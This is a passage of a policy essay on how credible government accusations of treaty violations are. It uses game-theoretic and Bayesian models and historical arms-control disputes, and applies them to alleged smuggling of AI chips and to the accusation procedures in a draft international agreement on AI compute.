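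Suppose a rival has between 0 and 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, with every number equally likely, and the accuser wants its allies to believe the total is 10,000 higher than it is. If the allies believed exact figures, an accuser that counted 40,000 would report 50,000. The allies would learn to subtract 10,000, the accuser would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

The accuser can still credibly report whether the number is above or below 30,000. Allies who hear "below" assume 15,000, the average of that range, and allies who hear "above" assume 65,000. An accuser that has counted exactly 30,000 wants its allies to believe 40,000. Both averages are 25,000 away from that, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If its count is smaller, it prefers "below", because "above" would alarm its allies more than it wants. If its count is larger, it prefers "above".

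If the accuser wanted to overstate the number by only 5,000, it could credibly say which of three ranges the number fell in, with boundaries at about 13,000 and 47,000. If it wanted to overstate the number by 25,000 or more, nothing it said would be credible. A vague accusation may therefore be the most an honest accuser can get people to believe, and a precise figure without evidence deserves no more trust than a rough one. If Washington's interests are closer to those of Dutch officials than to those of Malaysian officials, it could convey more detail to the Dutch, even with no evidence to show either.

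The model assumes that lying has no consequences for the speaker and that listeners know exactly how biased the speaker is. Governments do suffer when others expose a lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying, which puts its model between this one and those in which people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Speakers still exaggerate, but listeners who expect this can correct for it. The exception is the largest claims, because speakers with different facts all make the same claim.

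### Building credibility and spending it

Governments make accusations repeatedly, and people remember how earlier ones turned out. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show that it is reliable only through its actions. Even a dishonest speaker may therefore tell the truth for a long time to build a reputation, then exploit it by lying when the gain is large enough.

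Suppose allies think an accuser is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. An honest accuser is right 90% of the time and an opportunist 60%. Each claim that proves right multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.5, so after five in a row the allies are 88% sure the accuser is honest. If the next claim proves wrong, the odds are divided by four, which cancels more than three correct claims and takes the allies back down to about 65%.

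A record of honesty on small matters is weaker evidence about a large one, because an opportunist would wait to lie until it had the most to gain. A government might report dozens of shipments of smuggled chips accurately and still invent a huge hidden cluster as an excuse to leave a treaty.

The accuracy of past warnings can also be hard to judge, because a warning may prevent the event it predicts. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, say this happened in 1961, when Britain feared an Iraqi attack on Kuwait.

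### Accusations that hurt the accuser

A government that loses something by accusing will accuse less often, but its accusations deserve more belief. In the table, such a government accuses half as often as the first accuser when the cluster exists, but only a tenth as often when it doesn't. Its accusation therefore raises the probability that the cluster exists to 63%, compared with 25% for the first accuser's.

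*Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reviews research that fits this reasoning. Terrence Chapman argued in 2007 that the UN Security Council's approval of a policy is especially convincing when it goes against the preferences of powerful members. Harlan Cohen and Ryan Powers found in 2024 that accusations from the "wronged country" had weak effects because people considered them less credible.

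Nvidia might be the most convincing accuser of a Chinese company over illicit compute, because it has repeatedly played down smuggling and would invite tighter controls on its own sales by confirming it. But outsiders often misjudge an accuser's interests. An official who admits that export controls have failed may seem to be speaking against their own interest, but may want stricter controls.

### What survey experiments found

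In October 2024, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey to test how people outside the great-power blocs react to accusations. They first asked respondents how likely they thought it was that Russia had broken the laws of war, and how much they trusted the United States and the International Criminal Court. Everyone then read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One randomly chosen group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read the same accusation from the Court.

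On average, people who read the American accusation thought Russian guilt less likely than people who read no accusation, and were less willing to support sanctions. The Court's accusation had almost no effect on average, but two groups reacted in opposite ways. Among people who trusted the Court and had doubted Russia's guilt, belief in that guilt was 65 on a 100-point scale, compared with 62 without the accusation. Among those who distrusted the Court and already thought Russia guilty, it was about 3 points lower. Either shift alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups probably isn't.

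Chaudoin and Lim explain backlash with Bayes' rule. If people think a source is wrong more often than right, its accusation is evidence of innocence. For example, if they initially see a 10% chance of guilt and expect the source to be right 40% of the time, whether or not the accused is guilty, an accusation lowers their estimate to about 7%. Trust in the United States was lowest in Turkey, where it averaged 36 out of 100, compared with 55 for the Court.

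Making the accusation lowered people's trust in the United States by about 1.5 points and raised their trust in the Court by 1.8. The model doesn't fully explain this, since trust in the United States fell even among people who had trusted it and already believed Russia was guilty. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people may assume a court has weighed the evidence.

These effects are small, and they come from a single sentence about war crimes, a subject on which most people already had opinions, whereas few people in Indonesia have an opinion about DeepSeek's chips. The study also measured the public, not the officials who decide whether to inspect a data center. Even so, Washington shouldn't assume that accusing China loudly can do no harm. Beijing runs the same risk. Chaudoin and Lim cite a 2023 study in which positive Chinese messages persuaded Indian respondents but Chinese attacks on the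 United States backfired.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose among responses to hypothetical cyberattacks. The less certain the attribution, the less they supported retaliation. Uncertainty reduced their support much more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. Americans may therefore accept weak evidence against China that they would reject against an ally such as the Netherlands.

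*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports two more experiments on Americans. In one, respondents reacted similarly when independent observers endorsed a claim about who was behind a cyberattack. In the other, which linked blame for an attack to retaliation, Democrats seemed to answer strategically. When people say they believe an accusation, they may partly be expressing what they want done about it.

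### After Iraq

The false claims about Iraq's weapons damaged American and British credibility for years, according to Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023). The damage was evident in August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus. British intelligence judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron asked Parliament to support a military response in principle, and conceded that there was no "100% certainty" about who had done it, according to HuffPost UK. He said Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion.

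Jack Straw, who had closed the 2003 Iraq debate as foreign secretary, recalled that the House had approved that war by 412 votes to 149 (Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013)). In 2013 the government lost its vote on Syria by 285 to 272 (UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013)).

It is hard to tell how many of those MPs doubted the accusation and how many simply didn't want another war. Channel 4 News (2013) reported that British support for the Iraq war had fallen from 66% when American troops entered Baghdad to 27% by March 2013. A voter could fully believe the accusation against Syria and still expect intervention to go badly. Since the government lost by only 13 votes, either doubt about the accusation or reluctance to go to war could have decided the result.

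Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian officials cited the "so called" intelligence of 2003 on Iraq to discredit the new warnings, according to Dylan and Maguire. When the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, described an alleged Russian plan to fake a pretext for war, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price said he had just delivered it. Lee replied that Price had only made "a series of allegations". Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* similarly argued that officials never gave the public any means of checking their claims about Russian disinformation.

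Some allied officials disbelieved the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, mainly because an invasion seemed irrational. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, write that French military intelligence knew about the build-up but thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost". The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told the CIA that an invasion was not going to happen, and was in Ukraine for talks when it began. Washington had suggested dates for an attack, including 16 February, that passed without one.

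Bayes' rule shows how allies could hear the same warning and still reasonably disagree. If a warning triples the odds of invasion, an official who thought the chance was 60% should raise it to 82%, and one who thought it was 10% should raise it to 25%. The United States and Britain also shared raw intelligence with allies in private, which ought to have moved the doubters further, but the French service was persuaded only on the evening before the attack.

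Gustafson and colleagues think the accurate warnings about Ukraine partly restored the reputation of American and British intelligence. They worry that officials have since been weakening that reputation by publicising assessments in which analysts had only low or medium confidence. One official said it "doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about ...". In Sobel's terms, a government that does this risks losing the reputation it gained over Ukraine after one or two mistakes.

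### The claim about DeepSeek

The same method applies to the US official's February 2026 claim that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, though all the inputs are guesses.

A reasonable prior for the claim might be 40%. DeepSeek had good reason to want the best chips, prosecutors had already exposed large smuggling schemes, and The Information had reported the story in December. But The Information's sources were anonymous, and DeepSeek might have managed with older or Chinese chips. Suppose the chance of such a statement was 30% if the claim was true, since governments often keep quiet about violations, and 10% if it was false, since the dispute over H200 sales gave some officials a motive to make it anyway. The statement then triples the odds, raising the probability to 67%.

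| Prior | Statement multiplies the odds by 1.5 | By 3 | By 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 60% | 69% | 82% | 90% |

So sensible people could have ended up anywhere from 27% to 90%. The calculation also assumes the official's statement was new information. If the official was one of The Information's sources, the prior already accounted for most of it, and the probability should have stayed close to 40%.

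DeepSeek's silence is only weak evidence of guilt, because accused parties rarely admit anything. If DeepSeek would stay silent 90% of the time when guilty and 70% of the time when innocent, its silence raises the probability of guilt only from 67% to 72%.

The traces that Will DePue found in the model's weights in November matter far more. His method was right about all 24 models whose hardware was already public, and a common rule of thumb for such a record puts the chance of an error on the next model at 1 in 26, or about 4%. If the method always detects Blackwells when a developer has used them, a match multiplies the odds that the developer used them by 26. That raises the earlier estimate of 67% to 98%, and a sceptic's 27% to about 91%. The earlier estimates therefore make little difference, but the result still assumes that the chips that generated the starting weights also did the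 training.

The match does not help determine whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia, as the official thought likely. Suppose that DeepSeek did use the chips and that, before the official's statement, they were equally likely to be in China or abroad. If the official was twice as likely to place them in China if they were there as if they were abroad, the probability that they were in China rises to about two-thirds. If the official would have said the same thing either way, the probability stays at about 50%.

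The official was right about the type of chip, but that is only a small reason to trust the claimed location, since anyone could have taken the chip type from The Information's report. A serial number from the site, like the one in the Shanghai loan papers, would be much better evidence than a second unnamed official.

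## How arms-control accusations were settled

Nobody outside China can go to Inner Mongolia and check whether DeepSeek has Blackwell chips there. Governments have made weapons accusations that were just as hard to check, and some are old enough that historians know how the disputes ended.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *After Detection, What?*, a 1961 article in Foreign Affairs, that proving a violation doesn't stop it. Negotiators were then focused on detecting secret nuclear tests. Iklé thought that a government tempted to cheat would care mainly about how the injured country would respond once it detected the violation. The response might be very limited, since democratic leaders would have to persuade voters to pay for new weapons.

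Suppose a state gains 3 from a violation and would lose 20 from a serious response (the numbers are illustrative, not Iklé's). If the chance of detection is 90% and the chance of a serious response after detection is 10%, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, so it gains more from cheating than it expects to lose. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 2. With detection still at 90%, a 30% chance of a serious response would raise the expected loss to 5.4, which is more than the gain.

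### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side could build radars to warn of an attack, but only along its borders and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country might guide interceptor missiles. Radars for tracking objects in space were allowed anywhere.

In July 1983 American intelligence spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes, from a leaked secret report, the exchange that followed in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments privately raised complaints about their arms treaties. The American commissioner asked Moscow to stop building. His Soviet counterpart called the charge "groundless"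 and said the radar would track spacecraft. The American replied that it was in the wrong place and pointed the wrong way to watch Soviet spacecraft reach orbit or land, and that it looked like radars Moscow had identified as missile warning stations.

The matter soon became public. On 5 August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) criticized the Reagan administration for being "strangely silent". On 23 January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report (Reagan Library, 1984) in which his administration found that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty. A year later the administration said without qualification that it did.

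Soviet officials knew the charge was right. Michael Krepon wrote in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that the treaty would have allowed a radar at Norilsk, in the far north, but building there would have been extremely difficult. The defence ministry chose Krasnoyarsk to save money and relied on the claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in December 1986, which Hoffman made public in *The Glasnost tours* (2010).

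The CIA had worked out the radar's purpose and the reason for its location by June 1986, Hoffman adds, but it did not declassify that analysis until 2000. Meanwhile, American hardliners correctly called the radar a treaty breach but wrongly presented it as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. The breach was hard to dispute because prominent supporters of arms control, including the former defense secretary Robert McNamara, also rejected the Soviet story, even though they did not want the treaty to fail.

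In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought three members of Congress to the radar site, and they took more than 1,000 photographs there. The visit hardly affected the legal question, since satellites had already shown where the radar stood and which way it faced. Moscow spent the next two years seeking something in return for giving up the radar. At one point it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

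In private talks in August 1988, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested blocking part of its beam and letting Americans inspect the result, and later proposed that the two countries run the radar jointly. He also asked that Washington not "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The Americans refused everything short of demolition. Washington had told Moscow it would conclude no more strategic arms agreements until Moscow corrected the violation, according to a briefing paper for the incoming president in another State Department *Editorial Note*.

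Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such an agreement. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state that the radar would come down. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about bargaining over the radar in November 1987.

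### Yellow rain

Reagan's 1984 report also contained a graver accusation in firmer language. The administration found that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly violated" its obligations on toxin warfare.

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). The physical evidence he cited was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a laboratory had found trichothecenes, a family of fungal toxins. Moscow denied the charge.

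The United Nations sent experts, but they could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. Outside scientists obtained some samples and found under the microscope that the yellow spots were almost entirely pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to defecate. In 1984 a newspaper report, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*, described a shower that fell on researchers in the field for five minutes and left about 200 spots per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover. An unnamed State Department official admitted that bees might account for some of the samples.

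The rest of the evidence also weakened. Laboratories had found the toxins in a few samples from alleged attack sites and in none of 57 others. In 1987 *Time* reported that alleged witnesses had withdrawn their accounts, according to declassified files from the American investigating team. Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson concluded in 2008 that the government had not used reliable methods to interview witnesses or do its laboratory work, according to the Belfer Center's *The Yellow Rain Affair*.

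Most scientists who studied the samples accepted the bee explanation. It accounts for the spots but cannot rule out the use of another chemical against the Hmong. The US government never formally withdrew the charge. It repeated the accusation in its 1987 compliance report (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987).

The 1984 finding also accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive germ weapons programme, and that was true, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

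### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground excavation in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea had frozen its plutonium work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Officials feared that the tunnels, at Kumchang-ri, would house a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium.

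North Korea denied the accusation and asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. In March 1999, after months of negotiation, it agreed to visits. The United States promised more food aid at about the same time but insisted that it was not paying for access.

A US team visited the site in May and found extensive, empty tunnels. The State Department reported that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or unfinished, and that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a reactor. The department could not rule out some other nuclear purpose. A second team found no significant change a year later.

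The negative finding was fairly convincing. North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have changed the shape of the tunnels. The visits saved the Agreed Framework for a time, but it broke down in 2002 over a different accusation, about uranium enrichment, which the two governments did not resolve by a visit.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed these missiles.

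Russia began testing a new cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013 and formally accused Russia in a compliance report in July 2014, but did not name the missile. Russian officials replied that they did not know which one the Americans meant. By early 2017 Russia had deployed it. That November an American official publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said it could not fly 500 kilometres.

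In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let states test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at ranges over 500 kilometres if they used a fixed launcher. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile one, so neither kind of test looked like a breach on its own.

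Coats released no tracking data, presumably because it would have revealed how the United States collected it. American officials had shared more with allies in private, and in December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia was in violation.

Russia countered that American target missiles, armed drones and a missile defence site in Romania all broke the treaty. The Romanian launchers were similar to ones that fire cruise missiles from ships. American officials said the land version could not fire them, but sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family.

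In January 2019 the Russian military displayed the launch canister of its 9M729 missile to journalists and foreign officers. American and other NATO representatives did not attend. Seeing the canister could not have settled the dispute over the missile's range.

The United States eventually responded to Russia's violation by giving notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty ended on 2 August, which freed Russia from the rule it was breaking. Krepon guesses that Russia's generals had wanted for years to recover weapons that Gorbachev gave up. He adds that Moscow did not have to take all the blame because President Trump was willing to withdraw first.

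### The signal from Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the blast by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock and the seismic signal is weaker. China and the United States have both signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force.

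American officials had voiced suspicions about Chinese nuclear testing since 2019. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this accusation was the first to say directly that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned any such test.

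On 17 February Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw presented evidence of an alleged secret Chinese nuclear test. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He would not tell NPR whether the government had other intelligence, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

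That omission matters because a matching signal would be strong confirmation if a spy had already named the date, but analysts searching years of records for something suspicious near Lop Nur would probably have found a candidate anyway. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of data from the test-ban monitoring network for an area about 750 kilometres across. His software matched faint signals against recordings of earlier events and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining.

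The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the network, responded on the day of the accusation. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date (CTBTO, 2026). After Yeaw gave the time, Floyd reported two very small events 12 seconds apart. He said that both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can identify nuclear tests, and that the CTBTO could not establish the cause from its data (second CTBTO statement, 2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the signal had some features of an explosion. But an earthquake recorded well at only one station could look similar, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

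Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, leans towards the American view but calls the evidence inconclusive. He cites the State Department's estimate of an apparent yield of 10 tons of TNT. If decoupling in rock weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield was 200 to 400 tons, and he argues that a blast of that size was probably nuclear. His argument is partly circular, because the larger figure depends on assuming that China was hiding a test. Without decoupling, the signal fits a conventional explosion of about 10 tons, which the treaty allows.

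Rombach also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. The two locations the CTBTO published are about 59 kilometres apart, much too far for that. The locations may be imprecise, since NORSAR could not determine the location precisely either.

Satellite images did not help settle the accusation. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible from above.

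China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. The United States did have a use for the charge, since Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before he accused China, and Rombach notes that American policy allows a return to testing if another state tests. Yet Rombach, Rodgers and Bermudez all think renewed testing would help China more, because the United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45. It is therefore not clear that the country had a motive to make the charge, even if officials who want to test did.

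Rombach goes too far in arguing that continued Chinese secrecy would be strong grounds for concluding that the test took place. China was secretive about its nuclear sites long before the accusation, and it also declined a Biden administration invitation to visit the American test site in Nevada.

The treaty allows inspections in such disputes only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), it is doubtful that anyone can settle the matter objectively without inspections so long after the event. The paper cites a 1997 case in which the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test.

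On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled blast looks like, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The results may improve detection of future tests, but they cannot provide more recordings from 2020.

### What ended a dispute

| Dispute | Detected | Accused in public | What the accuser showed | Who could judge | The accused's answer | How it ended |
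|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | January 1984 | Position and direction of a huge building | Anyone with a satellite picture and the treaty | It tracks spacecraft | Soviet admission, October 1989 |
| Yellow rain | Refugee reports from the late 1970s | September 1981 | Refugees' accounts and a few toxin readings | Scientists with samples | Flat denial | Most scientists rejected the charge; Washington never withdrew it |
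| Kumchang-ri | By August 1998 | August 1998, through a leak | Almost nothing | Visiting American specialists | Denial, then a price for access | Visitors found empty tunnels, May 1999 |
| 9M729 missile | By 2013 | July 2014 | The name in 2017, an account of the tests in 2018 | Allies who saw intelligence | Denial and counter-charges | Treaty ended, August 2019 |
| Lop Nur | Signal recorded June 2020 | February 2026 | One weak seismic signal | Seismologists, but only in part | Groundless, a pretext | Unsettled |

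Accusations about a fixed site were the easiest to settle. Satellite images could show that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was somewhere the ABM Treaty did not allow, and visitors could see that North Korea's tunnels at Kumchang-ri were empty. But nobody could determine the range of Russia's 9M729 missile by looking at a parked launcher.

A data center is most like Kumchang-ri, because the site is visible from above but its contents are not. Inspecting one would be easier than judging a missile, since inspectors can read the model number on a chip. However, the owner could move the racks out in days, and it took nine months to get Americans into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. After such a delay, inspectors could use the remaining power and cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much compute the building could have held, but not whose chips had been there.

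Access also depends on the accused, and an innocent state may refuse it. In 1985 the Pentagon published a drawing of a Soviet laser at Sary Shagan firing into the sky, and claimed that the Soviets had lasers able to attack satellites. In 1987 Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev invite Americans to see the site. According to Hoffman, party officials rejected the idea because visitors would notice how old the equipment was. When Americans visited in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers no stronger than industrial ones sold in the West.

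Shared technical records narrowed the disputes but did not end them. Both governments can argue about Lop Nur from the same monitoring data, so nobody has to rely on Yeaw's word that a signal existed. Independent laboratories could check the physical evidence for yellow rain, but the accuser refused to accept the result. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons later gave its members the right to demand challenge inspections, which might have got investigators to the alleged yellow rain attack sites while the evidence was fresh.

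The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, mainly because Gorbachev needed a strategic arms treaty that the Americans would not sign while the radar stood. Washington had held the same proof in 1984. The United States never took its strongest legal step, declaring a "Material Breach", which could have justified ending the ABM Treaty. Two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to declare one.

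Russia's leaders wanted nothing from Washington badly enough to give up the 9M729 missile. China's leaders do want a concession on chip export controls, but they have little reason to admit to anything while Washington refuses to discuss those controls.

### Complaints that stayed private

These five disputes are a biased sample, because those that were settled quietly tend to be forgotten. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that before Reagan took office, Moscow had either adequately explained or stopped the practices that Washington challenged in the Standing Consultative Commission. In 1975, for example, the Americans complained that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air defence radar against missiles, and the activity soon stopped. Moscow complained about shelters covering American missile silos during construction work, and Washington eventually removed the shelters.

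Suppose governments raise 100 complaints and settle 80 of them privately. If outsiders learn of 5% of the settled complaints and 90% of the rest, they know of 4 settled complaints and 18 unsettled ones. They would conclude that 82% of complaints go unsettled, when the true figure is 20%.

Publicity may also have caused some of the failures. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public allegations of Soviet cheating between 1981 and 1985 made it harder for the commission to hold useful discussions. But the Krasnoyarsk complaint was first raised there in private and made no progress, so privacy did not guarantee a settlement.

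The known accusations over AI chips probably have the same bias. If American officials have privately persuaded a cloud company in Malaysia to drop a Chinese customer, neither the company nor the officials have much reason to mention it.

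## Handling accusations in an agreement on AI compute

No government has signed an agreement on AI compute, so the only procedures for handling accusations under one come from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most complete set. It is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would ban the largest training runs and require member countries to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body would collect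 the registers, coordinate monitoring and receive intelligence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research institute RAND, concentrates on measuring what registered chips do and includes a short guide to acting on ambiguous findings. Scher's 2026 paper on restricting research proposes international search warrants. Both works and the draft include some protection for whistleblowers and trade secrets. False accusations get much less attention. The draft has no penalty for a government that makes one, the guide covers only what to do about the accused, and Scher warns in general terms that bad actors could misuse monitoring for political repression.

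Suppose the United States and China have joined the draft agreement, and an employee tells American intelligence that a warehouse in Inner Mongolia holds 2,000 unregistered H100-equivalents.

### Asking the accused first

Under Article XI of the draft, Washington can send its concern to Beijing, with copies to the Council and the head of the technical body. Beijing then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The procedure is modeled on the chemical weapons treaty, which allows ten days. Baker and colleagues also start with a request for clarification, and cite arms control research that recommends a standing commission of experts to handle such questions.

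Asking the accused state for an explanation also warns it. It has five days to reply, and inspectors take another day to arrive, so it could empty a warehouse before they get there. 2,000 chips fit in 250 servers, which a few lorries could carry. A government with a tip about a small site should therefore request an inspection immediately, as the draft allows. Asking first makes more sense when the evidence can't disappear, for example when two registers disagree or the dispute is about the meaning of a rule.

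The draft sets no limit on the number of questions, so a government could ask about dozens of buildings it doesn't really suspect in order to learn which ones the rival's military uses. It could also announce each concern to the press on the day it raises it, for the reasons given in earlier sections. An agreement could require the accuser to name the rule and the facts at issue, and to keep the matter private until the five days are up. The accused would then have a reason to answer on time, and the accuser could still go public later.

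### Passing intelligence to the inspecting body

Intelligence services and inspectors need each other because, as Acton points out, services are better at finding the first signs of a hidden activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an accusation.

Under Article X, a division of the technical body would take tips from governments and whistleblowers. It would have to protect state secrets and could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If the United States submitted the employee's report on the warehouse, China would be entitled to read it.

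Scher and colleagues included this rule because they expect both governments to insist on checking compliance themselves. They mention the custom that an intelligence service doesn't share a partner's secrets without permission, but they didn't write it into the article. Washington would probably respond by sharing as little as it could, and an honest request would then look much like a bluff.

The obvious fix is to let states withhold intelligence from the state it concerns. But a state that can't see the evidence against it can't point out a forgery, so the inspecting body would have to check for itself whether documents are genuine, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with the Niger letters.

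### The UN inspectors in Iraq

During the inspections of Iraq in the 1990s, an intelligence service used inspectors to collect information for itself. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so governments lent it experts, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

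Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment and moved them ahead of inspections. From 1996, inspectors intercepted Iraqi radio messages to learn how the officials did this. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who led much of this effort until he resigned in 1998, later described how American, British and Israeli intelligence helped.

That eavesdropping served UNSCOM's purpose, but in March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also been spying without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations transmitted the pictures. According to the newspaper, the technicians who installed the stations were American agents who had hidden antennas inside to pick up Iraqi military communications.

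Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often as an excuse for obstruction, and the report showed that Iraq was partly right. By then the inspections had collapsed. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed it that December, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. Meanwhile, Western agencies had to rely more on informants such as Curveball, who was lying. Scher and colleagues mention UNSCOM only as background to the bombing, which they cite as a precedent for using force against a violator.

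It is hard to know how much harm the spying did, since Iraq was obstructing inspections before anyone proved that the spying had happened. The Security Council took the problem seriously enough to replace UNSCOM in 1999 with a commission that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. Under the draft agreement, information would openly flow both ways, and China would know in advance that Washington would see everything the inspectors learned.

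### Getting inspectors to the site

Washington now asks for a challenge inspection. Under the draft, it needs "credible information" and the consensus of the Council. China sits on the Council, so it could veto an inspection of its own warehouse, and the United States could do the same when accused. Malaysia would have no seat at first, so it could not veto an inspection.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, but its rules differ in several ways:

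| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Chemical weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | Any Council member, even if it is the accused | Three quarters of the treaty's executive council, with accuser and accused not voting |
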